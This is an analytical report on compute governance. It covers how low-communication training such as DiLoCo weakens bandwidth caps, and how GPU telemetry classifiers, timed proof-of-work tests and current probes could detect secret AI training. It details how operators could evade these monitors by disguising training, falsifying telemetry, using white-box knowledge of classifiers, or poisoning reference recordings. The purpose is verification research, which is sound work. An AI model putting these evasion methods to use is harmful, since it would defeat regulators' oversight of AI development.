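Bandwidth caps are based on the assumption that chips in a large training run must exchange results at every step. Researchers have been trying to remove this need, mainly so that developers can spread a run across several sites. One of the best-known methods is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Several groups of chips each train their own copy of the model for many steps, then average the resulting changes to the weights and continue from the combined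 result.

The table shows what this would do to the example of 150 pods with 10-second steps. It assumes that chips stop computing during each exchange and that each pod sends its 2 terabytes only once.

| Link out of each pod | Time for one exchange | Run time if pods share every step | Run time if pods share every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 gigabytes per second | 2.2 seconds | 1.2 times as long | Practically unchanged |
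| 100 gigabits per second | 160 seconds | 17 times as long | 1.16 times as long |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1,600 times as long | 17 times as long |

If pods shared their results only every 100 steps, a regulator would have to lower the cap from 100 gigabits per second to 1 to slow the run as much as before. Inference customers could still send and receive text, but loading a large model would take more than four hours. Training methods that also compress the data, or send it while the chips continue computing, would require an even lower cap.

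These run times assume that the pods still need the same number of steps to produce an equally good model, which is uncertain. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) compares small language models by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. With two groups of machines, perplexity rose from 34.1 in ordinary training to 35.4 when the groups shared every 128 steps, and to 36.4 when they shared every 512. With four groups, sharing every 128 steps gave a slightly better result than ordinary training. At this scale, sharing less often therefore seems to make the model only modestly worse, and sometimes may not make it worse at all. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) describes earlier experiments with models of up to 10 billion parameters and up to 500 times less communication, but notes that few researchers have tested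 how well the models perform specific tasks after further training.

*DiLoCoX* (2025) trained the largest model in these experiments, with 107 billion parameters, over links of 1 gigabit per second. Training processed 3,728 tokens per second, compared with 10.4 for ordinary training over the same links. The model's error was 7.7% higher than with ordinary training, mostly because of the compression. Without compression, the error was only 3% higher, but the speed fell by more than two-thirds.

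This is weaker evidence than the model's size suggests. The decentralised-computing company 0G explains that the run lasted only 4,000 steps and that the researchers simulated the slow links in software. Processing 3,728 tokens per second with a model of this size takes about 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly what six H100s achieve in training. At that rate, reaching 10^25 FLOP would take more than 130 years. A larger cluster would be faster, but the experiment does not show how well the method would work on one.

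Google has tried a newer version, Decoupled DiLoCo, in its own data centres. The technology site Vucense reports that the model had 12 billion parameters and was trained on chips in four US regions, with links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. According to Google DeepMind (2026), training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods and needed no new custom networks between the facilities. The speed-up is relative to conventional training over slow links, so it does not show how the method compares with a single well-connected cluster. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) also calls its own comparison of step times somewhat contrived, because the researchers did not try to get more than the minimum bandwidth. Still, the test used real data centres and links about as slow as a strict cap would allow.

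Small pods may still be partly effective against such methods. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* reports results that matched ordinary training with up to eight copies of the model, whereas the example here would need 150. More copies may train less efficiently, so a regulator could combine a low cap with a low limit on pod size. That would also restrict far more customers who have nothing to do with frontier models.

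Low-communication training also gives monitors less information. A run that shares its results every 100 steps sends about a hundredth as much data as one that shares them every step, and a verifier may find its traffic harder to distinguish from routine copying between data centres. O'Gara and colleagues expect this kind of training to weaken checks on cluster configuration and workloads the most, and to affect licensing and location checks less because those apply to each chip separately.

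The methods will help some developers more than others. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes companies that spread a run over several large clusters from communities that pool their computers over the internet. Epoch AI finds that the communities' training runs are growing about twentyfold a year and could technically work at frontier scale, but thinks the communities are unlikely to assemble a frontier amount of computing power this decade. A large company or a state may already own enough chips and would only have to connect them. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* therefore argues that regulators must look for runs spread across many sites, including those that developers have split up to avoid registration.

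## Host software that detects training from GPU telemetry

A monitoring agent uses the telemetry that GPUs already supply to the host, so it doesn't need the new equipment or firmware that caps and taps on the links between chips need in every cluster. The agent polls these readings at regular intervals, attributes them to a process or job, adds them up and sends the result to an administrator. Data centres already run such agents to find faulty chips and track customers' use. To monitor training, someone would also have to infer from the readings what kind of work the GPU was doing.

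### What a tally for one process contains

Nvidia's driver has an accounting mode that can record usage statistics for each process separately. Nvidia's reference page *nvmlAccountingStats_v2_t* lists the fields in each record, which include the process's ID, start time, active time on the GPU, and peak memory use. Two other fields give the percentage of the process's lifetime during which at least one kernel was running and the percentage during which the GPU was reading or writing memory.

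The record doesn't include a count of operations or any information about the model, the data or the other processes in the run. A process that trained on an H100 for a day might leave a record of 24 active hours, 98% utilisation and 75 gigabytes of memory, but a weather simulation could leave the same record. Utilisation measures how long the GPU was busy, not how much arithmetic it did, so multiplying it by the chip's peak rate can overestimate the operations performed. In this example, an official who did so would get 8.4 × 10^19 FLOP, about 2.4 times what a chip running at 40% of its peak performs in a day.

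Accounting mode does not slow the GPU, but its records are easy to lose. Nvidia's *Accounting Statistics* explains that the mode is off by default and turns off again whenever the driver unloads. An administrator can also switch it off or clear the records of finished processes. The driver stores a fixed number of records and overwrites the oldest, so a busy machine can lose some unintentionally. The mode is also unavailable on GPUs that the administrator has partitioned with Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature. These limits matter far more to an outside verifier than to an owner checking its own machines, because the administrator works for the operator.

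### From processes to jobs

Data centres usually collect telemetry through Nvidia's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), which runs as a background service on each server. Nvidia's *Feature Overview* includes a sample report on one process that ran for 110 seconds. A star marks the figures specific to that process: its start and end times, duration, peak memory, and the number of other processes that competed for the GPU. The energy, power, clock speeds and utilisation are readings for the whole GPU while the process was running. The sample shows energy use of 15,758 joules. If two processes had shared the GPU for those 110 seconds, each report would show the full 15,758 joules, and adding the reports together would count the energy twice.

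A training process runs on one GPU, so the operator also needs totals for the whole job. DCGM can produce these, but according to Nvidia's *Job Statistics*, the client has to tell DCGM when the job starts and stops, and supplies its name. In Nvidia's example, the Slurm scheduler does this with scripts that it runs before and after each job, so the user's program needs no changes. The example job ran on eight GPUs for 49 minutes, used 4.1 million joules (about 1.1 kilowatt-hours) and drew 1,381 watts on average. The script saves the detailed report in the job's working directory under the user's account, where the user could presumably edit it. Nvidia suggests saving to a system directory instead if someone wants to combine reports from the whole system.

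A DCGM job report covers only the GPUs in one server, so a run on 30,000 GPUs, with eight in each server, would produce 3,750 reports. Someone would have to match the reports by job number and then join the jobs that make up a run with restarts. This would give the run's total chip-hours and energy, which no single GPU process can provide. But the total would depend on the scheduler's labels, which the operator controls.

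DCGM can also read finer counters with little overhead, including NVLink traffic and the share of time the tensor cores, the chip's matrix units, were active. The tensor-core counter gives a much better estimate of FLOP than utilisation does. In Nvidia's demonstration on an A100, the tensor cores were active about 93% of the time while the test program measured 253 trillion FLOP/s. Multiplying 93% by the chip's peak of 312 trillion gives 290 trillion, about 15% too high. That would be within the 30% tolerance in the European Commission's guidelines, at least for this simple test. The agent would also need to know the number format, because an H100 can perform twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones in the same time.

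### Recognising training from nine readings

Even a perfect FLOP count would not show whether a job was training a model. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether a classifier could identify training from basic NVML readings. They read nine signals once a second: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and data sent and received over the PCIe connection to the host. Reading these signals does not measurably slow the job or expose the model's weights or training data.

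The dataset contains about 117 GPU-hours of telemetry from nine Nvidia GPU models, ranging from a laptop's RTX 4050 to the B200. Of the 1,404 runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video processing. Nearly half of the training runs were disguised as something else.

The software divides each run into overlapping 30-second windows and calculates 166 statistics for each window. These include averages, ranges and measures of how regularly a reading rises and falls. It then classifies the window as training or not using a random forest, which combines the results of 400 decision trees. Across all nine GPU models, the software was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of the windows that contained training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of those that did not.

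Rahman and Tajdari never used windows from the same run both to build the classifier and to test it. The classifier could still have learned from another run of the same program, so they also tested it on workloads it had never seen. When none of the work was disguised, accuracy on these workloads averaged 97.6%. Classifiers built with eight of the nine GPU models were at least 99.4% accurate on the ninth. However, classifiers built on a single consumer GPU were often less than 50% accurate on data-centre chips, so a regulator would need examples from a good range of hardware.

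### Why training leaves a mark

Rahman and Tajdari attribute the result partly to the backward pass, which makes training on a token take about three times as many operations as inference, and roughly three times the energy. An operator can shift when this energy is used, but cannot avoid using it without giving up the weight updates.

This argument is correct for a fixed number of tokens, but the monitoring agent has no count of the tokens the GPU has processed. A GPU running at full power for an hour uses the same amount of energy whether it is training or running inference, though it processes more tokens during inference. Energy use is a helpful clue, especially since inference tends to draw less power in practice, but it isn't enough on its own to identify training.

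The ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic isn't enough to identify training either. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100, and 101 had ratios within the range for training. Some ways of processing a long prompt had ratios that matched training almost exactly. The classifier therefore relies on changes over time.

Training repeats a cycle of forward pass, backward pass and update, while text generation follows a different pattern. In *Minos*, Jain, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recorded the power draw of a language model with 8 billion parameters on an AMD chip. The model spent about one second reading the prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then about 2.2 seconds writing the answer, limited by memory speed. The researchers wanted to manage power in supercomputers, not monitor AI, but they also found that a single figure such as average power could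 not characterise a workload.

A commercial inference service handles many requests at once, and their phases overlap, so its power draw may be steadier than that of the model in *Minos*. Rahman and Tajdari list inference for many simultaneous users among the workloads they did not test, along with data processing and predictive analytics. Omitting this type of inference is a serious gap for a tool that cloud providers might use, because it may occupy a large share of their GPUs.

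### Tests with disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether an operator could fool the classifier by working on both evasion and detection over five rounds. In each round they developed new disguises, measured how many got past the classifier, and added the disguised runs to its training data. This produced 20 families of disguise. For the main test, they left one family at a time out of the training data and measured how often the classifier still recognised it. In the two "white-box" families, the evader had access to the internal workings of an earlier version of the classifier.

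| Test | Training detected |
|---|---|
| Disguises already among the classifier's examples | 100% |
| 18 unfamiliar families without white-box access, mean | 95.2% |
| The least-detected of those 18 families | 59% |
| All 20 unfamiliar families, mean | 92.2% |
| The two white-box families | 43% and 87% |
| Four families spread over several GPUs | 99.6–100% |

The averages weight every family equally, but an operator with a choice of disguises would use the one that worked best, so the lowest detection rates better indicate how the classifier would do against a capable opponent. Before Rahman and Tajdari retrained the classifier, its detection rate for some white-box runs was as low as 6%. Retraining raised it to 100%, but only because they had examples of the disguise. An inspector who had never caught a run disguised that way would not have those examples.

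Rahman and Tajdari describe white-box access as a disaster for the regulator, comparable to the theft of its software. Under a treaty, such access might be routine, because a state is unlikely to let a rival install secret software in its data centres, and many proposals for trusted hardware rely on both sides auditing the design. Rahman and Tajdari have released their classifier so that others can look for weaknesses. A regulator could keep the final version secret from companies, but probably not from another government.

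The multi-GPU results are the most relevant to large runs and the most encouraging. The exchange of data between chips seems to make training easier to recognise. But each test used a single server with at most eight GPUs, and the largest model trained had 70 billion parameters. In a run on 30,000 GPUs, the chips are spread across many servers, which communicate over a slower network. Rahman and Tajdari expect training at that scale to remain distinctive because it needs so much communication. Methods such as DiLoCo, which reduce that communication, might weaken the pattern, but these tests don't show by how much.

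They also argue that the remaining disguises would be too expensive at frontier scale. This is plausible, since a disguise that doubled the length of a 97-day run on 30,000 chips would add 2.9 million chip-days. But they leave measuring how much performance a white-box evader would lose to future work, and a government in a hurry might accept a larger loss than a company would.

A second source of readings, such as a power meter at the wall, makes disguise harder because it could reveal activity that the GPU's own readings miss. For 49 workloads, Rahman and Tajdari compared NVML's power figures with those from a smart plug on the same desktop computer. The two rose and fell almost equally during ordinary work. During some disguised runs, however, the rest of the computer drew 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts in undisguised AI and scientific jobs.

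### False alarms across a fleet

A false positive rate of 3.06% would produce many false alarms in a large fleet. If a provider had 100,000 GPUs and none was training, checking one telemetry window from each would flag about 3,060. If 1,000 of them were secretly training, the classifier would flag about 989 of those and 3,029 of the others, so only about a quarter of its flags would be correct. Checking every 30 seconds would produce 8.8 million false flags a day if none of the GPUs was training.

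The provider could investigate a GPU only after it had been flagged several times in a row. If errors were independent, requiring three consecutive flagged windows would leave only about three false alarms among the 100,000. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a classifier that mistakes one window of an unusual simulation for training will probably make the same mistake in the next, and the simulation may run for weeks. Repeated checks would not remove these systematic errors, and the published rate does not separate them from random ones.

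Tests on undisguised work alone produced far fewer errors. A classifier built with data from all nine GPU models made no mistakes on new undisguised runs. The 3.06% comes from data that also included disguised runs, which suggests that learning to recognise disguises makes the classifier more likely to flag honest work. Rahman and Tajdari point out that users can adjust the balance between false alarms and missed training by changing the confidence threshold for flagging a window. A regulator looking for secret training might accept more false alarms than a cloud provider that doesn't want to wrongly accuse its customers.

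Using the scheduler's records to group flags by job would help more. If the classifier flags nearly all of a job's 3,000 GPUs for a week, random error is an unlikely explanation. If it flags only 90 of them, the job probably isn't training. Grouping also helps the provider estimate the size of the run, which matters because most training is lawful and far below any threshold, and a correct flag on one GPU shows only that it is training something.

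### Reinforcement learning

Rahman and Tajdari's training runs covered image classifiers, language models of several sizes and fine-tuning of existing models. Their list of workloads does not include reinforcement learning, so the 98.2% figure does not measure how well the classifier would recognise it. This is the most important gap in the tests, because developers now use a large amount of compute for reinforcement learning.

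Much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes to generating attempts at a task, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, compared with 6 for training on that token. If the developer trains on all of the model's output, generation makes up 25% of the operations. If it trains on only the best tenth, generation makes up 77%.

Generation's share of chip time can be even higher, because memory speed often limits generation and leaves much of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused. If the chips performed operations during generation at a fifth of the rate they reach in training, generation would take up 94% of the chip-hours in the second case.

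Developers can generate text on some chips and update the model's weights on others. The classifier would then correctly label most of the chips as running inference. A verifier who counted only the chips labelled as training would measure a run of 10^26 FLOP as 2.3 × 10^25, even though the generation would count towards the legal total under the European Commission's guidelines. The GPU's power draw and memory use cannot show where the text goes afterwards, but network records or the logs of a FlexHEG processor might show it.

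Ansari raises a related concern that training and inference may become more alike as developers spend more computation on each answer and adapt models after release. Workload classification depends on the two having different signatures. Retraining the classifier on examples of reinforcement learning might well work for chips that alternate between generating text and updating the model's weights, but it would not help with chips that only generate text.

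### The cost of more detailed readings

An agent could read many more than nine signals. WAVE, a system published by Xu and colleagues in 2026, uses 24 counters for each kernel to check which inference workload a GPU is running. According to Rahman and Tajdari, it identifies the workload with 87–93% accuracy, but its overhead is between 1,200% and 5,300%. Jobs would therefore take 13 to 54 times as long, and a 97-day training run would take between 3.5 and 14 years. WAVE is this slow because it relies on Nsight Compute, an Nvidia tool designed for debugging individual kernels.

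The two accuracy figures are not comparable, because WAVE distinguishes between kinds of inference while Rahman and Tajdari separate training from everything else. But the methods' different overheads affect how each could be used. An operator willing to lose 1% of its computing time could apply WAVE to 16 to 72 seconds of work per GPU each day. That might be enough for spot checks on a declared workload, provided the operator could not predict them. Continuous monitoring would need a method with much less overhead.

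Doing the checking on the chip itself could remove some of the overhead. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) compares a running GPU program with a reference recorded during a trusted run. It divides the program into short segments with markers between them and checks each segment's instruction and memory counts. In software on two Nvidia GPUs, the method detected attacks on GPU programs with up to 100% accuracy under controlled conditions. But the counters were slow to read, the profiling tools added overhead, and data centres often disable access to such counters because they can leak information about other users' work. Almusaddar and colleagues therefore designed a version with small additions to the chip, which would slow programs by an average of 4.6%.

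ShadowScope could help confirm that a GPU ran the program its operator had declared, which is close to what Baker and colleagues want to learn from network taps. It does not detect training. A verifier would first need a trusted reference for the declared program, and the operator would have to add the markers. The design also assumes that the attacker is another user with no special privileges, and that nobody can alter the counters. An operator hiding a training run has every privilege on the machine, so the verifier cannot make these assumptions.

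### Falsified telemetry

An NVML reading passes from the chip's firmware through the driver and a software library to the agent, and then over a network to the verifier. An operator that owns the machine controls everything after the firmware. It can replace the software at any of these points with a version that sends invented numbers or readings saved from a genuine inference job. Even an accurate classifier would then label the false readings as inference. Simpler tallies of chip-hours and energy can be falsified in the same way. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) starts from the premise that current GPUs provide little telemetry that an outsider can trust, and that a capable adversary can modify or virtualise the GPU itself.

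Rahman and Tajdari accept that their results hold only if the readings are genuine, and list three guarantees the hardware would have to provide. The agent must read the counters through a path the operator cannot alter, for example from protected firmware on the GPU. The chip must sign the readings with a key the operator cannot extract, and include a fresh random number from the verifier so that old readings cannot pass as new. Finally, the machine must attest to the agent, including the classifier's settings, because otherwise the operator could install a version that labels everything as inference.

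All three guarantees are necessary. If the readings are false when they reach the agent, a signature only proves that they did not change afterwards. If the agent is genuine but its reports are unsigned, the operator can replace them before they reach the verifier. The H100 already has secure boot and attestation, but these would have to cover the whole path from the counter to the report. The verifier would also have to trust the manufacturer that supplied the firmware. A data centre could therefore install the classifier now, but an outside verifier could rely on it only after a change to the firmware or the hardware. Probes on the power cables might be one way around this, because they do not use the operator's software.

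GPU readings are more trustworthy when a cloud provider monitors its tenants. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a tenant controls its own programs but not the host's operating system or the hypervisor, the software that divides a server among its users. The provider can then collect genuine readings through the operating system or hypervisor without new hardware. This arrangement fails on a rented server where the tenant has installed its own operating system. It also requires the regulator to trust the provider, which may be the company training the model.

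### A public telemetry observatory

The tests used servers of eight GPUs, and data from large runs is still scarce. Companies that train frontier models have this data but are unlikely to publish it with labels showing what each job was doing. Under a September 2026 proposal, publicly funded clusters would publish their GPU readings, labelled by workload, in a shared archive called the Open Compute Verification Observatory. Researchers could use the archive to develop and attack classifiers. The suggested starting point is Alps, a Swiss supercomputer with more than 10,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, on which researchers trained the open language model Apertus.

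Storage would not be a problem, since nine readings a second from each of 10,000 chips, at four bytes per reading, come to about 31 gigabytes a day. In 45 seconds, such a cluster would produce more readings than Rahman and Tajdari collected in their whole study. Most of the cluster's readings would be nearly identical because thousands of chips would be doing the same work, so the archive would need to cover many different jobs to be useful. Recordings of reinforcement learning and of inference for many users at once would fill the two largest gaps in the existing tests.

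The observatory is modelled on Galmon, a network of volunteers who began tracking Europe's Galileo satellites after the system failed for a week in 2019. They could do this without permission because Galileo broadcasts its signal to everyone and the EU publishes the format. But GPU readings stay inside the data centre unless the operator releases them. A voluntary archive would therefore cover the clusters that nobody suspects, and a company could join it to appear open without accepting any real checks. The data would also be available to anyone trying to disguise a training run.

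An archive of GPU telemetry would let researchers measure a classifier's error rates before a government relied on it. Public clusters could record a month of ordinary work on thousands of GPUs and count how many jobs the classifier flagged by mistake. They could later add network taps, electromagnetic sensors and signed readings, and compare each with the basic telemetry on the same jobs. None of this requires an agreement between rival states. At some point, the people running the archive would have to include deliberate attempts at deception, because honest workloads cannot show how a classifier performs when an operator tries to mislead it.

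## Timed tests and current probes that bypass the operator's counters

Signed readings would solve the problem of falsified telemetry, but they need firmware or hardware changes that manufacturers have not made. Until they do, a verifier could measure a GPU's activity without using its counters. Researchers tried two ways of doing this in 2026. One is to send the chip a task and time the answer, which will take longer if the chip is busy with something else. The other is to clamp a current probe to the chip's power cable.

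### Four timed tests

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, by Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, describes four timed tests for cases where the operator may have modified both the host and the GPU. The tests do not rely on Nvidia's confidential computing mode, which isolates and encrypts work on the H100, because other researchers have broken it cheaply and Nvidia does not claim that it resists advanced physical attacks.

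In each test, the verifier sends the GPU a problem that includes a fresh random number, so the operator cannot prepare the answer in advance. The GPU must return the correct answer in about the time an idle chip of the same type would need. Each test loads a different part of the chip, so delays also give some indication of which part is busy.

The parallel puzzle is a form of proof of work, a technique best known from cryptocurrencies. The GPU has to find an input whose hash is below a given value, which it can only do by trying inputs until one works. Thousands of cores can search at once, and the chosen hash function needs about a megabyte of memory for each search, so other work slows the puzzle if it competes for cores or memory.

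The time to solve a single puzzle depends heavily on luck, so Monfared and colleagues recommend using at least 20. Suppose an unoccupied chip takes one second per puzzle on average. To reject such a chip no more than 5% of the time, the verifier has to allow 27.9 seconds for 20 puzzles. A chip that other work had slowed to an average of 1.4 seconds per puzzle would still pass about half the time.

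Sequential delay functions remove most of this luck. The GPU squares a number, divides the result by a very large fixed number and keeps the remainder. It then repeats this with the remainder, about a million times in some of the experiments. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra cores cannot speed up the chain, although a GPU can run hundreds of chains side by side. The GPU also returns a short proof, which the verifier can check without repeating all the squarings. Solving times are nearly constant, so a small delay is easier to notice. This test runs on the chip's general-purpose cores and is most sensitive to other work there.

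Language models do over 90% of their arithmetic as matrix multiplication, mostly on the tensor cores, so the matrix test makes the GPU multiply pairs of large random matrices until the hash of a result is low enough. On the H100, each matrix had 32,768 rows and columns, and one multiplication took about 7 × 10^13 FLOP. The verifier can check the answer with roughly 2,000 times less arithmetic by multiplying each matrix by a few random vectors. With five vectors, a wrong answer has at most a 3% chance of passing. Rounding complicates this check, as it does when a verifier re-runs part of a training run, so the check must allow small differences or use whole numbers.

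The memory-residency check looks for other data on the chip rather than other computation. The verifier first fills much of the GPU's memory with incompressible random data. It then asks at unpredictable times, up to two minutes apart, for a hash that requires reading this data in a random order. If the operator has moved the data to the host's memory to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch it over the slower PCIe connection, and the answer arrives late.

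### What the timed tests can detect

Monfared and colleagues ran the tests alongside language models on an H100 and on a T4, a much smaller data-centre GPU. On the T4, a model with 7 billion parameters delayed the parallel puzzle more than one with 1.1 billion did. Larger models also caused longer delays in the matrix test on the H100.

The memory-residency check gave the clearest result. With 60 gigabytes of test data, the H100 took over 350 milliseconds longer to respond when the data was in the host's memory rather than its own, and a remote verifier could still easily detect the difference. A model with 72 billion parameters did not fit in the GPU's memory alongside the test data, so some of the test data spilled into the host's memory and caused a visible delay.

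All of these models were running inference, so the experiments show that the tests can detect a busy chip, but not that they can distinguish training from other workloads. They also do not show how often the tests would be wrong, because Monfared and colleagues did not choose a threshold or measure false alarms or missed detections.

Three of the tests make the GPU compute continuously, which uses power and slows legitimate work. The memory-residency check uses little power and hardly slows a model that fits in the remaining memory, but on an H100 it leaves the model only 20 of the 80 gigabytes. A provider whose trillion-parameter model fills 25 H100s would need 100 to run it alongside the check.

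The check might hinder a secret training run much less than an honest provider. If a developer spread the 16 terabytes of training state for such a model over 2,000 chips, each chip would hold 8 gigabytes and have 12 left for intermediate results. The check could therefore quadruple the number of chips an honest provider needs and still leave enough memory for a large training run.

Timed tests seem better suited to chips that are supposed to be idle, for example because a treaty has suspended their use. The verifier could fill nearly all of their memory and occupy all of their cores without affecting any customers, though it would have to pay for the electricity. A chip that was secretly doing other work would then have difficulty finishing the tests on time.

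An operator could also have a different chip answer the problems. The tests are slow on ordinary processors, and GPU models round numbers differently, so the verifier can detect an answer from the wrong model of GPU but can't tell which of two H100s produced it. Monfared and colleagues consider this acceptable. If every chip is under test all the time, the operator gains nothing by using a spare, because the spare is then busy in the other chip's place. But if the verifier tests only a few chips at a time, a few spare H100s could answer for a large cluster.

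### A current probe on one GPU

A probe on the power cable uses none of the chip's computing time. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) attached one to an H200, a successor to the H100 that has more memory. The probe is a coil around the cable that picks up the magnetic field from changes in the current. It took about ten million readings per second, whereas the NVML classifier read its signals once a second. Even an operator who controls everything on the machine cannot edit these readings without access to the probe.

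Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 930 five-second traces of undisguised work. They recorded 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each during inference and three kinds of training. They also recorded 25 workloads unrelated to AI, including sorting, copying data and leaving the GPU idle. Their classifier first separates AI from other work and then separates training from inference. It put 97% of traces in the correct category, even though it had not been trained on the language models in the test. Labelling every trace as training would have been correct 55% of the time.

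The optimiser update is the clearest sign of training. The GPU does a lot of arithmetic during the forward and backward passes, but the update is limited mainly by memory speed, so the current drops briefly. Most of the useful signal changes slowly enough for much simpler equipment to record it. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the data to about 38,000 readings per second, accuracy fell by only two percentage points, to 95%.

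Five-second recordings may be too short for a large training run. Every training trace in the study contained at least one complete update, but in the earlier example of a trillion-parameter model on 30,000 chips, each step took about 10 seconds. Many five-second recordings of that run would contain no update. A verifier could record for longer, but would then need to retest the classifier.

The inference traces also covered only part of what a commercial service does. In all of them, the model processed a batch of text in one pass, as it does when reading a prompt. None included the token-by-token generation that produces a chatbot's answers, so the 97% figure does not measure how often the classifier would mistake generation for training.

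### Disguised training and its cost

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded another 680 traces in which they disguised training as inference, using four methods on all 17 models. One method uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. For each disguise, the table compares a classifier trained only on undisguised work with one also trained on the other three disguises. Detection rates are 95% intervals across the 17 models, and speed losses are for four of those models.

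| Disguise | Detected without examples of disguises | Detected with examples of the other three | Loss of training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser update split into parts | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Training slowed down | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Training mixed with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| LoRA mixed with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |
| LoRA mixed with inference, using an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 34–69% |

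When LoRA training is disguised as inference, the optimiser update takes up only about 1% of the recording, so it has little effect on the averages that the classifier uses. An added rule changes the label from inference to training if the current has a single short, deep drop whose frequencies match those of an update.

This rule is an improvement, but its results may be optimistic. Gargiulo and Kulp added it to catch the disguise that their classifier often missed. They also set its threshold so that it would cause no extra false alarms on their undisguised recordings, but it could still cause some on new ones. An operator that knew about the rule might find a way to make the drop less distinctive, which the study did not test.

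A 28% loss of speed would lengthen a 97-day training run to 135 days, and a 69% loss would lengthen it to 316. LoRA also limits what the model can learch because it changes so few weights, so it is poorly suited to training a new frontier model from scratch. The disguise that was hardest to detect is therefore more of a concern for secret fine-tuning than for a run that has to pass a compute threshold.

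### Flagging anything that the operator has not declared

A classifier may fail when an operator invents a disguise that is not among its examples. To avoid this, the verifier can record the work that the operator is allowed to do and flag anything that looks different, as Scher and Thiergart described in their survey of verification mechanisms. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested this approach, which he calls a signature check, with a probe on one H200.

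The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current, including undisguised training, five kinds of disguised training and work unrelated to AI. All the AI workloads used one small language model with 168 million parameters.

The signature check scores five-second windows of the recordings, with a new window starting every second. It uses an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that split the windows at random. A window unlike the others is separated from them after few splits and gets a high score. Kimpson built the forest only from declared work, then set the threshold so that 5% of windows from separate recordings of declared work exceeded it. An alarm begins when three out of five consecutive windows are above the threshold.

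On the test day, Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training, each lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, within declared inference. He excluded four that the recording had cut short, and the monitor detected the other 188. In 47 of these, an alarm was already on when the training began. Kimpson counted those 47 as detections only if the monitor had flagged no more than a fifth of the windows between episodes. In the other 141, the alarm came a median of 3.0 seconds after the training began.

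These episodes all used the same disguise, in which training and inference took turns on the GPU. In separate recordings, the check flagged every window in which training ran as a second process alongside inference, and at least 99.9% of the windows for each of the other disguises.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The GPU generated text for less than half an hour, without a false alarm, and processed no prompts. With so little data, Kimpson can say only that the rate during text generation is probably below 6.3 alarms an hour. Even one alarm per 8.8 hours on each GPU would mean about 82,000 a day across 30,000 GPUs, so inspectors would have to group alarms by job, as they would with the NVML classifier.

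The difference between declared and hidden work was also small. The threshold was 0.629, and the disguised run most similar to declared work had scores as low as 0.658. When Kimpson recalculated the threshold from different combinations of the calibration recordings, it ranged from 0.545 to 0.641. Any of those thresholds would still have caught the run, but the margin might be too small with a less stable GPU or a more varied workload.

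### Loud and silent failures

The monitor's reference consists of recordings of declared work, one part used to build the forest and the other to set the threshold. Kimpson distinguishes two ways a bad reference can make the monitor fail. In a loud failure, the monitor raises alarms on declared work, so the inspectors learn that something is wrong. In a silent failure, it misses hidden training and raises no alarms on declared work.

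Kimpson tested a case in which an operator honestly declares all three kinds of work, but the inspectors build their reference from text generation alone. The monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the GPU was idle. So many false alarms would make the monitor unusable, but they would also keep anyone from trusting it.

He then added idle recordings to the part of the reference that sets the threshold, but not to the part that builds the forest. Idle windows got high scores because the forest had no examples of them, and this raised the threshold to 0.786. Hidden training now scored below the threshold, so the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no alarms on declared work, so the operator would have looked compliant to the inspectors.

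An operator could deliberately cause a silent failure by running training while the verifier makes the recordings. Kimpson measured the effect by adding windows of ordinary training to the reference. Adding only 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of threshold recordings stopped the monitor from detecting the disguised run most similar to declared work. Adding about four minutes to nearly an hour of recordings for the forest made the monitor miss all full fine-tuning, although it still flagged all LoRA training.

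Inspectors can look for silent failures by running a known training job and checking that the monitor flags it. One such run would have exposed the monitor with the misplaced idle recordings, which flagged 0.17% of the windows of ordinary training, while the working monitor flagged all of them.

However, this control does not reveal every failure. After Kimpson added the 90 seconds of training to the threshold recordings, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but missed the disguised run. Ordinary training differed enough from declared work to exceed the higher threshold, but the disguised run did not. Kimpson therefore recommends controls that resemble declared work as closely as the hidden training would. The verifier then needs examples of disguised training, but only to test the monitor.

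The verifier also has to make sure the operator is not training during the reference recordings. Nuclear inspectors who compare warheads with a template have a similar problem, because they first need to know that the template is a real warhead. In their RAND paper on verifying international agreements, Baker and colleagues proposed recording permitted work on the verifier's own hardware. That would keep the operator away from the reference recordings, but recordings from the verifier's chip would then have to match the behaviour of the operator's chip.

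A single visit may not be enough. Kimpson made small references from about four minutes of text generation on one day. They flagged an average of 29% of the text generation from other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same run. The full reference, which covered several days, flagged only 0.6% of text generation on the test day.

### Learning what to look for

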